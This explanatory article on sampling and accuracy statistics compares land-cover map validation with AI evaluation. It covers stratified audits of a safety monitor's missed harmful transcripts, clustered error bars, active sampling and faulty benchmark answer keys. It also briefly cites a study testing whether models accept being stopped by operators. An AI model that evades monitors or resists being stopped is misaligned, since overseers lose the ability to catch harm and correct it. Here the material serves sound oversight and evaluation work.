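Neyman's formula requires the proportions that the audit is meant to estimate, so assessors often start with a pilot sample. Tyukavina and colleagues work through an example in Nepal, with 100 pilot points in each of six strata. From the pilot, they estimated forest loss at 2.9% of the country, with a standard error about a fifth of that estimate. According to the formula, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take 1,366 points in all, compared with about 3,300 for a simple random sample. The stratum where the map showed loss already had enough points. More than half of the additional points went to land mapped as stable non-forest, because it covers 46% of Nepal and one of its 100 pilot points turned out to be forest loss.

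In the deep interior of stable forest, the pilot found no loss, so the formula allocated no points there. Without the pilot points, following the formula would have given those pixels no chance of selection, and the sample would no longer have been a probability sample. The guidelines replace the zero with a small made-up proportion, such as 0.0001, because finding no loss at 100 points doesn't establish that a stratum has none. If a pilot audit of unflagged transcripts finds nothing harmful, the company should likewise assume a small nonzero proportion of harmful transcripts.

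### Strata taken from the map under test

Auditors can sort transcripts into strata by the monitor's own flags without making their evaluation of the monitor circular, because the strata only affect how many transcripts are read from each part of the population. Within each stratum, the auditors read a random sample and decide for themselves what is harmful, and the weights correct for the uneven coverage. If the monitor flagged transcripts at random, harmful ones would be equally common in both strata. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size.

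Each transcript's weight depends on the stratum from which the auditors drew it. If the company updates the monitor during the audit, and the new version flags one of the 400 transcripts drawn from the unflagged stratum, that transcript keeps its weight of 245. If the analyst records the original strata and their sizes, the same sample can also be used to assess the new version or a competing monitor. Map assessors reuse samples this way to compare several maps.

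Some researchers still avoid such strata. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (September 2026) checked three maps of cultivated land in a block of countryside in Maine, including the US Department of Agriculture's crop map. They chose 385 simple random points, the number that the sample size formula gives for a 5-point margin when p is 50%. They argued that stratifying by the official map's classes would "presuppose the very labels" they wanted to test. The drawback was that only 61 of the 385 points turned out to be cultivated. They estimated the official map's user's accuracy for cultivated land at 69%, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way.

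Strata from the official map would not have biased their results, because only the labelling has to be independent of the map, and their two interpreters worked without seeing its classes. A simple random sample does have practical advantages for comparing three maps, because it favours none of them and the raw counts need no weights. Assessors who choose one can also recover some precision through post-stratification, which means sorting the sampled points into strata after the draw and weighting each group by its known size. This can't add points in the rare class, though.

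### Questions that come in groups

Reference data cost less to collect in a few small areas than across a whole country. In cluster sampling, an assessor draws blocks of land at random and checks all or some of the pixels in each. The accuracy estimate stays unbiased, but the map's labels for neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so ten pixels from one block usually carry less information than ten scattered across the country.

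The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. When ρ is 0, cases from the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and clustering costs nothing. When ρ is 1, every case in a cluster gives the same result, and the cluster is worth a single case.

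Many benchmarks are clustered too. A reading test might have 100 passages with five questions each, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 227 independent ones. For a model that scores 70%, the usual formula gives a margin of 4 points either way, but the correct margin is about 6.

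Miller brought this correction into AI testing in a 2024 paper on error bars for language model evaluations, which recommends clustered standard errors. To compute one, a tester subtracts the model's overall score from its score on each question and adds up the differences within each passage. The tester then squares each passage's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions:

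SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where s_ic is the score on question i of cluster c, s̄ is the overall score and n is the number of questions. When a model does well on some passages and badly on others, the differences within a passage have the same sign and produce large totals. When a passage makes no difference, they mostly cancel out. The tester doesn't need to know ρ, but does need a fair number of clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give the usual minimum as about 50, below which the formula tends to understate the error. A benchmark built from a dozen long documents doesn't meet it, however many questions it asks about each.

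Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster, and the design effect can be large. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 language models 225 short scenarios that test cultural values, and asked most models about each scenario 30 times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, so the 30 answers were nearly always the same. The design effects ranged from about 23 to 50. A typical model's 6,750 answers carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, and treating them all as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

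Repeats are useful when a model's answers vary, but they reduce only part of the uncertainty. With N questions answered K times each, the variance of the score is

(B + V/K) / N,

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and V is the average variance between its answers to one question. If B is 0.15 and V is 0.06, answering each question ten times cuts the variance by about a quarter. Putting the same effort into ten times as many questions would cut it by 90%. Repeats are therefore worth paying for mainly when good new questions are scarce. Setting the temperature to zero is not a way round this. Miller warns that it may simply move the variation from between answers to between questions, or bias the score.

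*MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, follows Miller's recommendations and runs every configuration three times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same principle to safety testing. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, one of which is whether a model accepts being stopped by its operator, and put each question in six different wordings. He treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent cases, so he estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with their six wordings kept together.

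Like clustering, grading by an LLM judge can make published error bars too short. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual standard error does not account for the different grades that another judge model, or another wording of the judge's instructions, would have given. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected margins of error were two to three times as wide.

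Messing also found that the problem gets worse as the test grows. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of cases rose. The design effect helps explain why. If one judge with one set of instructions grades everything, the whole test is in one respect a single cluster, and extra cases shrink the interval without reducing the error they all share. Using several judges and several wordings can fix this. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his tests came from the models, not the judge. This doesn't necessarily contradict Messing, because Kaplan compares a model before and after a change using the same judge, so many of the judge's peculiarities cancel out.

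### Letting predictions choose the cases

Stratified selection has begun to spread in AI testing. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) traces its recent use in machine learning to two 2024 papers, one by Fogliato and colleagues and one by Fisch and colleagues. Stratified selection works best when the tester can guess in advance which strata have the most mixed results.

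Active inference takes the idea further and gives each case its own chance of selection. Suppose a tester has N questions but can afford expert grading for only a few of the answers. A cheap program predicts the chance f_i that the model answers question i correctly. The tester selects questions with a higher probability π_i where the prediction is close to 50%, and a lower one where it is close to 0 or 1. The estimated score is

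(1/N) Σ [ f_i + (s_i / π_i)(y_i − f_i) ],

where s_i is 1 if an expert graded the answer and 0 otherwise, and y_i is the expert's grade. The estimate starts from the average prediction and then corrects it with the errors found in the graded sample, each weighted by the inverse of its inclusion probability. If the program gives an answer a 90% chance of being right, the tester selects it with a probability of 1 in 10, and the expert finds it wrong, the correction subtracts 9 from the sum. That one error stands for about ten like it. The correction step alone, without the uneven selection, is known as prediction-powered inference.

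Two papers from October 2026 measured how much the uneven selection helps. Skalnes and Oberst improved on a common procedure that selects each case independently with its own probability, so the sample size varies by chance. They fixed the sample size and compared their method with a simple random sample that used the same predictions. On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, their intervals were 11 to 41% narrower. To get the same precision, a simple random sample would have needed from about 1.25 to nearly 3 times as many labels.

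None of that data came from AI tests, but *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) included two sets of benchmark questions: the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and 9,574 from five other benchmarks. Its method picks one question at a time from those still unanswered and updates its predictions after each result. The researchers tried it on about 2,200 language models per set, using between 2.5 and 25% of the questions. On both sets, at every sample size, it gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling, and the intervals contained the true score about as often as they should.

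This success depended on good predictions. Wu and colleagues could draw on many other language models' past results on the same questions, which a tester with a new benchmark doesn't have. Their method beat uniform sampling on five of the seven datasets they compared in full. It did worse at every budget on the other two, a survey about online scams and a collection of chemical compounds tested against HIV. Updating the predictions made them less accurate on both, and the method did better when the researchers kept the original predictions.

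A badly biased predictor can do more damage. Skalnes and Oberst distorted one so that it put Donald Trump's approval at 65% when the true figure in the survey was 30%. Their method's typical error was then 86% larger than that of a simple random sample. Milder bias did little harm. A program trained on Californian incomes overestimated average incomes in four other states by 8 to 29%, but using it to select people still reduced the error by about 15% in each state.

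When labels are scarce, a tester can also draw cases uniformly and use cheap information, such as an LLM judge's grades, only in the analysis. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* to estimate scores on subgroups of questions. For each subgroup, their estimate was 2.7 to 11 times as efficient as one from expert labels alone.

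The most worrying result for safety testing is that confidence intervals from active sampling can be unreliable when the events are rare. Wu and colleagues estimated the rate of fraud among 142,404 credit card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. With a budget of 2.5%, or about 3,560 labels, their method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 65% of runs. Two other active methods reached 82% and 63%, while uniform sampling reached 92%. The researchers suspect the cause was 39 frauds to which the prediction program had given a chance of less than 1%. Active methods seldom select such cases, and a sample that misses them all gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, because it contains none of these large errors. Coverage was this poor even though Wu and colleagues' method spread half of its selection probability evenly over the remaining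 transactions.

Harmful transcripts that a monitor misses closely resemble those 39 frauds. For an audit of a few hundred transcripts, two or three strata with a generous fixed number of unflagged cases are therefore safer than a method that uses the monitor's own confidence to choose each next transcript. Active selection becomes more attractive when harmful cases are common enough for the audit to find dozens of them, or when plenty of past results are available to predict the new ones, as with a well-used benchmark.

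## What does one overall score hide, and how should two systems be compared?

The monitor in the audit example caught an estimated 62% of the month's harmful transcripts, and 80% of its flags were correct. Overall, it labelled 98.6% of the transcripts correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 97.4%, because only 2.6% of the transcripts were harmful. The two monitors therefore differ by only 1.2 points in overall accuracy, even though the second would catch no harmful transcripts.

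A map can also have high overall accuracy while missing every change. If 5% of a region has changed, a map that shows no change anywhere is 95% accurate. For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues require every assessment to report overall accuracy, user's and producer's accuracy for each class, a standard error for each of these figures, and the full confusion matrix, with its cells given as shares of the total area. The matrix lets readers answer questions that the assessor didn't foresee. For example, they can merge conifers and broadleaved trees into a single forest class and recalculate accuracy, or weight a missed clearing ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

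### Guessing and declining

A language model that doesn't know a fact can guess and risk being wrong, or decline and leave the user without an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Suppose one model gets 66 of 100 questions right and guesses on about 60% of the rest, while another gets 60 right and guesses on 5% of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

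| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guesses often (about 60%)** | 66 | 20 | 14 | 77% |
| **Seldom guesses (5%)** | 60 | 2 | 38 | 97% |

The first model ranks higher on correct answers. But the second model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good. The usual benchmark score counts a wrong answer the same as declining to answer, so it rewards guessing.

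### The kappa coefficient

Two figures for each class are awkward for anyone who wants to say which map is best. In the early 1980s, map assessors began to use a single figure called the kappa coefficient, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen had proposed in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement, which for a map is its overall accuracy, and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. The usual estimate of p_e assumes that the map and the reference hand out labels independently, each at its own actual rate. In the forest example, the map labels 20% of the sample forest and the reference labels 24% forest, so p_e is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76, or 65.6%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.77.

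Kappa is zero for the monitor that never flags anything, which helps explain why people liked kappa. Pontius (2000) noted that many remote sensing specialists and statisticians were urging colleagues to adopt it.

The most basic objection is that chance doesn't matter to someone using a map. A traveller who finds forest where the map shows forest has no reason to care whether the classifier was lucky. The estimate of chance agreement is also debatable. Foody (1992), in *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment*, showed that a map with 76.6% accuracy and a kappa of 0.60 scored about 0.69 under two other ways of allowing for chance. Pontius argued that standard kappa is usually unsuitable for maps because it is meant for cases where the investigator has no control over how common each label is, whereas map makers try to get those proportions right.

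Kappa is also hard to interpret. Foody, in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* (2020), calculated that a map with 95% overall accuracy can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900, depending on how common the classes are and where the errors fall. In one of his examples, overall accuracy and both producer's accuracies are about 95%, but kappa is only about 0.6, which counts as "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale. That map does have a serious weakness, as kappa suggests, because only 40 of the 87 cases it assigns to the rare class belong there. But readers can identify that problem from the rare class's user's accuracy of 46%, not from a kappa of 0.6.

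In a 2011 article, Pontius and Millones called for "Death to Kappa" and proposed splitting a map's total error into two parts. Quantity disagreement comes from showing too much or too little of a class, and allocation disagreement comes from putting the right amount in the wrong places. The forest map shows 20% forest where the reference shows 24%, so 4 points of its 8% error are quantity disagreement. The other 4 points are allocation disagreement, because 10 pixels wrongly mapped as forest offset 10 of the 30 that the map missed.

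Pontius and Millones also observed that kappa had rarely, if ever, changed the conclusion of an accuracy assessment. But half of the relevant papers in the years after their article still reported it, according to a review that Foody cites. He suspects this is because researchers follow precedent and popular software makes kappa easy to calculate. Stehman and Foody compare kappa to the human appendix, which usually does no serious harm but has no necessary function. The 2025 guidelines still discouraged its use, more than forty years after its introduction.

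AI leaderboards often average several benchmarks into one index, which can hide as much as kappa does. A model that scores 90 on programming and 50 on factual questions gets the same average as one that scores 70 on both, though few users would consider the two models interchangeable. An index can still be useful for tracking broad progress, and its publisher can avoid most of the harm by printing the component scores next to it.

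An index is less suitable as a safety threshold. Foody points out that nobody can set a sensible target for kappa in advance, because its value depends on a class mix that the assessor doesn't yet know. A developer can decide in advance that a filter must catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly block no more than 1% of harmless ones. If the requirement were instead an index value of 80, a system with a dangerous weakness in one area could still pass by doing well in another.

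### When a good global map fails in one country

A map's accuracy varies from place to place. Persistent cloud may leave few usable images of one country, and another may have small, mixed fields that the classifier confuses. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise caution in using a map validated only globally for a single country, and recommend assessing the area of interest separately.

To report a map's accuracy for one country, an assessor starts with the global sample points that fall inside it, but there are usually too few. If the country covers 1% of the mapped area, a simple random sample of 2,000 points puts about 20 there. With an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 percentage points takes about 246 sample points, so the assessor must draw more than 200 more at random within the country. If these extra points also enter the global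 estimate, all the points in that country need smaller weights. Assessors who know from the start which countries or continents they will report on can make each one a stratum.

In AI testing, the counterparts of countries are languages, subject areas and groups of users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's requests are in Swahili, and the chatbot answers 90% of requests well in every other language but only 60% in Swahili. Its overall score is 89.4%, so a failure that Swahili speakers would notice at once lowers the score by only 0.6 points. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 20 in Swahili, so a tester who wants to report on that language should make it a separate stratum.

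Testers who report scores for many groups should expect some false alarms. With 40 languages and a 95% interval for each, about two intervals will miss the true value by chance. A low score in one language is therefore a good reason to draw a new sample in that language before concluding that the model is worse there.

Some map makers publish the classifier's confidence for each pixel as a guide to local quality. Stehman and Foody warn that confidence is different from accuracy, since a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label. Similarly, a language model's stated confidence in its Swahili answers doesn't measure how accurate they are.

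### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Published accuracies for two maps are hard to compare if the assessors used different reference data or defined the classes differently. A fair comparison uses one reference sample and one set of definitions for both maps. Using the same sample also makes the comparison more precise, if the analyst uses a formula for paired data.

Suppose two models sort customers' emails by department, and each email has one right department. Model A is right 91% of the time and model B 89%. If a tester checks each model on its own random sample of 400 emails, the standard error of the gap is

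√(0.91 × 0.09 / 400 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 400),

or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is therefore 4.2 points either way, twice the size of the gap.

Now suppose the tester gives both models the same 400 emails. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores rise together and the gap between them hardly changes. Emails that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Only two shares affect the result: b, the share of emails that only A gets right, and c, the share that only B gets right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

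√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

If b is 5.5% and c is 3.5%, the standard error is 1.5 points and the margin of error is 2.9 points. The tester gets a more precise answer from half as many labelled emails.

Map assessors often use McNemar's test for this purpose, which uses the two counts. Here A alone is right on 22 emails and B alone on 14. Their difference divided by the square root of their sum is 8 / √36, or 1.33, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

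That result doesn't show that the models are equally good. The interval for A's lead runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, so the difference could be substantial. Stehman and Foody say that a claim of equivalence needs its own test. A company that wants to switch to a cheaper model could decide beforehand to accept a loss of up to 1 point, then check whether the whole interval stays within that limit.

### Sampling where the systems disagree

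If shared successes and failures cancel out, a tester who wants to know which system is better should spend most of the labelling effort on cases where the systems disagree. Lamarche, Santoro and colleagues (2017), in *Compilation and Validation of SAR and Optical Data Products*, used this approach for global water maps. They overlaid three older maps and separated the places where all three showed land, where all three showed water, and where they disagreed. The places of disagreement, mostly shorelines, lakes and river banks, formed an error-prone stratum that received half of the 2,400 planned sites. Interpreters produced usable labels for 2,110 sites, including 1,030 in that stratum.

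Over all the land together, the maps' overall accuracies were between 98 and 100%, because most of the land is obviously dry. In the error-prone stratum they ranged from 74 to 89%:

| Map | Overall accuracy | Producer's accuracy for water | User's accuracy for water |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAR-WBI** (radar) | 74% | 23% | 43% |
| **GIW** (Landsat) | 86% | 67% | 72% |
| **GFC-datamask** (Landsat) | 89% | 61% | 89% |
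| **CCI** (the team's own, combining the others) | 89% | 75% | 78% |

The last two maps still tie on overall accuracy. The other columns show that the CCI map detects more of the water and the GFC map has fewer false detections, so the choice depends on which error matters more.

The design also found far more of the errors that are usually hardest to catch. A sample of 2,000 sites would include about 4 where the CCI map misses water under simple random sampling, about 2 with strata based on the map's own classes, and about 70 with the team's strata. However, the design estimated the world's water area less precisely. Tyukavina and colleagues report that moving half of the sample to land where the maps agree would have cut the standard error of the area estimate by 22% but raised the standard error of the map comparison by 40%.

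A tester comparing the two email models can use the models' answers to form the strata. Both models sort 100,000 emails, which takes little effort because nobody has to check the results yet. They choose the same department for 90,000 emails and different ones for 10,000. Experts then label 200 random emails from each group.

| | Share of all emails | Labelled | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
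| **Same answer** | 90% | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| **Different answers** | 10% | 200 | 110 | 70 |

The raw totals suggest that A is right 75% of the time and B 65%. Both figures are far too low, and the gap is five times too large, because half of the sample comes from the most difficult tenth of the emails. Weighting each stratum by its share of all emails gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 91%, for A, and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 89%, for B. (The weights printed in the paper by Lamarche and colleagues divide by the sample size a second time, so anyone copying the method should use the plain shares.)

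Where the models give the same answer, the gap is exactly zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the 10% of emails where they differ. The margin for the gap is 0.1 × 1.96 × √(0.86 / 200), or 1.3 points, where 0.86 is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on an email in that stratum. A's lead of 2 points is now clear, although the experts labelled the same number of emails as in the simple paired test. The margin for each model's own accuracy stays at about 2.8 points.

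If the experts labelled 400 emails from the disagreement stratum and none from the other, the margin for the gap would fall to 0.9 points. But the tester would learn nothing about how often both models make the same mistake, so could not say how accurate either one is. The experts' labels also have to be right, because errors they share with one model can reverse the ranking.

Written answers are harder to divide this way, because two models seldom produce the same essay. A tester could instead have an LLM judge grade all the essays, then sample more heavily from pairs whose two grades are far apart. The judge's mistakes would make the sample less efficient, but they wouldn't bias the result as long as people grade the sampled essays and every pair has a chance of being selected.

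### Are neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard really different?

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper introducing a software library for such comparisons, re-examined nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The scores came from a 2024 paper and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, were not statistically significant.

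Nine models make 36 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce almost two false differences on average. Chandrahas therefore used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. All three doubtful gaps had a corrected p-value of 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

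"Three out of eight" overstates the evidence against leaderboards. By the ordinary formula for separate samples, each of the three gaps is more than two standard errors wide, so each would have been statistically significant if it had been the only planned comparison. Chandrahas also had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions, because only their average scores were public. He describes his count as an upper bound, since some questions are hard for every model and a paired test would account for that.

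A paired test could matter a lot for the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are 0.8 points apart. Suppose one model was right and the other wrong on 8% of the questions, which is a plausible but invented figure. The gap would then be 3.4 standard errors and would remain significant after the correction for 36 comparisons. Anyone could check this if the developers published which questions each model got right. The models would still need to have answered under the same conditions, and the 2024 paper doesn't say whether all its scores came from its own runs or some were copied from other developers' reports.

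## What happens to a score when the answer key or the grader is wrong?

The usual accuracy formulas treat every reference label as correct. People often call those labels "ground truth", but Foody (2024) notes in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* that many researchers avoid the phrase because it implies a perfect record of what is there, which rarely exists. Stehman and Foody describe the reference data as just another classification. Changing the name doesn't remove the errors, and Foody complains that his colleagues know about them but rarely do anything.

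Experts who label the same places from the same images often disagree. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a 2004 study of the Brazilian Amazon by Powell and colleagues, in which interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases. Foody reports an average agreement of 86% from the same study. Both figures can be right if the first counts every case on which any interpreter disagreed and the second averages over pairs of interpreters. Agreement was 92% for primary forest but only 49% for forest that had grown back. In a 2020 study by Pengra and colleagues, interpreters agreed 88% of the time overall, ranging from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land. Interpreters can also agree on a wrong label, so disagreement rates may understate the true error rate.

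### Independent errors

Suppose a class covers a share π of a region. The map labels a share m of each class correctly, and the reference labels a share r of each class correctly. The errors are independent, which means that within each true class, the reference is no more likely to be wrong where the map is wrong. The class then appears to cover

πr + (1 − π)(1 − r)

of the region. The map and the reference both assign the class to

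πmr + (1 − π)(1 − m)(1 − r),

and the apparent producer's accuracy is the second quantity divided by the first.

In an example Foody published in 2010, one class (here called forest) covers 20% of a region, the map is 90% accurate and the reference is 95% accurate. Of every 1,000 pixels, 200 are forest. The reference labels 190 of these as forest, but also 40 of the other 800, for a total of 230. The map labels 171 of the 190 and 4 of the 40 as forest. Measured against the reference, its producer's accuracy (the share of forest pixels it labels as forest) is therefore 175 out of 230, or 76.1%, although the true figure is 90%.

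| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the region** | 20% | 23% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 90% | 86% |
| **Producer's accuracy** | 90% | 76.1% |
| **User's accuracy** | 69.2% | 67.3% |

The damage is worse for rare classes. In another of Foody's examples, the class covers 0.5% of the region, the map is 70% accurate and the reference is 80% accurate. Of 100,000 pixels, 500 belong to the class. The reference labels 400 of them correctly but also assigns 19,900 other pixels to the class, so the class appears to cover 20.3% of the region, about 40 times its true extent. The producer's accuracy for the map appears to be 31% instead of 70%.

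Audits for harmful behaviour have the same weakness. In the earlier example of a monitor that flags harmful transcripts, auditors judged 4 of 400 unflagged transcripts to be harmful. If auditors mistakenly call 1 in 100 harmless transcripts harmful, they would label about 4 of the 400 harmful even if the monitor had missed nothing. Their mistakes alone could then explain why the monitor was estimated to catch only 62% of harmful transcripts.

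Errors in the answer key or grader that are independent of the system's own errors usually make the system look worse, because a good system has more right answers that can be marked wrong than wrong answers that can be marked right. If a map is 90% accurate and the reference is 95% accurate, 50 of every 1,000 reference labels are wrong. About 45 of them fall on pixels the map got right, and 5 on pixels it got wrong. With only two classes, those 5 count as correct, so the map's measured accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. For a two-class map with accuracy m and a reference with accuracy r, the drop is (1 − r)(2m − 1), so more accurate maps lose more.

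There are exceptions. In one of Foody's simulations of water mapping, independent errors raised the apparent user's accuracy because the reference data mislabeled land as water more often than water as land.

### Shared errors

The map and the reference can also be wrong in the same way at the same place. An interpreter who works from images similar to the classifier's may mistake young trees for shrubs, just as the classifier did. The comparison then counts the shared mistake as a correct label.

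In *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, Radoux and Bogaert (2020) measured both effects by simulation. They treated a detailed land cover map of southern Belgium as the truth and derived six less accurate maps from it. Then they created reference datasets with independent errors, and six more that each copied half of one map's errors.

| Map | True accuracy | Reference with independent errors (90.1% accurate) | Reference sharing the weakest map's errors (89.9% accurate) |
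|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest** | 79.8% | 72.2% | 89.8% |
| **Third weakest** | 83.2% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| **Best** | 93.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

Independent errors in the reference data lowered every map's score but kept the maps in the right order. With each of the other six reference sets, the map that shared the set's errors scored highest. In five of those six cases it was not the most accurate map, and in the most extreme case it was 13.5 points less accurate than the best one.

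The usual rule that a reference must be more accurate than the map doesn't prevent shared errors from distorting the scores. One reference set in Radoux and Bogaert's simulation was 96.0% accurate, better than any of the six maps, but it copied half of one map's errors. Against that reference, the map scored 96.0%, though its true accuracy was 92.0%, while the best map scored only 89.7%. Copying half of a map's errors is strong dependence, chosen for the simulation, and real reference data may share fewer. But an assessor can't tell from the scores how many errors are shared.

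A map's score can fall even when every reference label is right. When Radoux and Bogaert gave each reference point the right label but moved it by up to 1.5 pixels, the best map lost 9.7 points. Similarly, a correct program can fail a software test because the tester runs it on a different operating system from the one the test's author used.

### Why more cases do not help

As with the roadside sample, checking more pixels narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias. In Foody's first example, even 50,000 random pixels would give an estimate of about 86%, plus or minus 0.3 points, when the true accuracy is 90%.

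Tyukavina and colleagues draw a striking conclusion from this. They say that 100 sites with 99% accurate labels outperform 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels, so it is worth spending 100 times more effort on labelling than on collecting 100 times more sites. The yardstick is the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical distance from the truth:

RMSE = √(variance + bias²).

For a two-class map with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors, the large sample has a bias of 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 points, and a standard error of 0.3 points, which gives an RMSE of 4.0 points. The small sample has a bias of 0.8 points and a standard error of 3.1 points, which gives 3.2 points. The claim holds here, but it fails for less accurate maps:

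| True accuracy | RMSE, 100 labels at 99% | RMSE, 10,000 labels at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| **80%** | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| **90%** | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| **95%** | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The small sample is better when true accuracy is above about 86%. For questions with many possible answers, where a wrong answer almost never matches an error in the answer key, the threshold is about 81%. So the advice suits good maps and strong AI models, but not a model that solves half of its tasks.

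It also concerns how high a system scores, not which of two systems scores higher. If the label errors are independent of both systems, they shrink the measured gap between the systems by only a tenth in the two-class case, and the large sample gives that gap a far smaller standard error. A tester who only wants to know which system is better should normally prefer the 10,000 labels, as long as neither system shares their errors.

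### Faulty keys in AI benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove flawed problems from an older programming benchmark. Before its release in 2024, three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

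Most of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's problems.

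OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the number at 200. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

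Some of those faults raise scores, because incomplete tests let unfinished fixes pass. The best models already score 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken one, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard questions mentioned earlier, has similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised its questions and answers, which raised the scores of seven models by 8 to 11 points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the revised items alone.

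For some questions, more than one answer is defensible. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question about metal fatigue whose answer depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit. Map assessors can handle such cases by letting an interpreter record a second acceptable label for an ambiguous place and counting the map as right if it matches either one.

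*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the largest corrections, made when experts regraded several benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 to 3 percentage points. On three other physics benchmarks, the experts examined 152 cases and attributed only 4 to the model and the other 148 to errors in the benchmark or the grader. On two of those three benchmarks, graders that follow fixed rules caused most of the errors.

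These corrected scores could be too high. If auditors review only the failures, they can raise a score but not lower it, because they never see wrong answers that match a wrong key. To avoid this, they would also have to check a random sample of the successes.

Filtering out the questions that models can answer, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did, helps explain why so many keys are wrong. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 95 sound questions survive, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because models "fail" those too. About a third of the finished benchmark is then faulty. (The numbers are invented.)

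### Finding the errors

Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so most recent audits use AI models to choose which items people should check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this for a test of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models ranked the 4,917 items by how strongly their predictions contradicted the existing labels. Human experts then judged the suspicious items under a fixed rule, and the panel's vote did not count toward the final label. The paper acknowledges that this process does not count errors outside the suspicious group.

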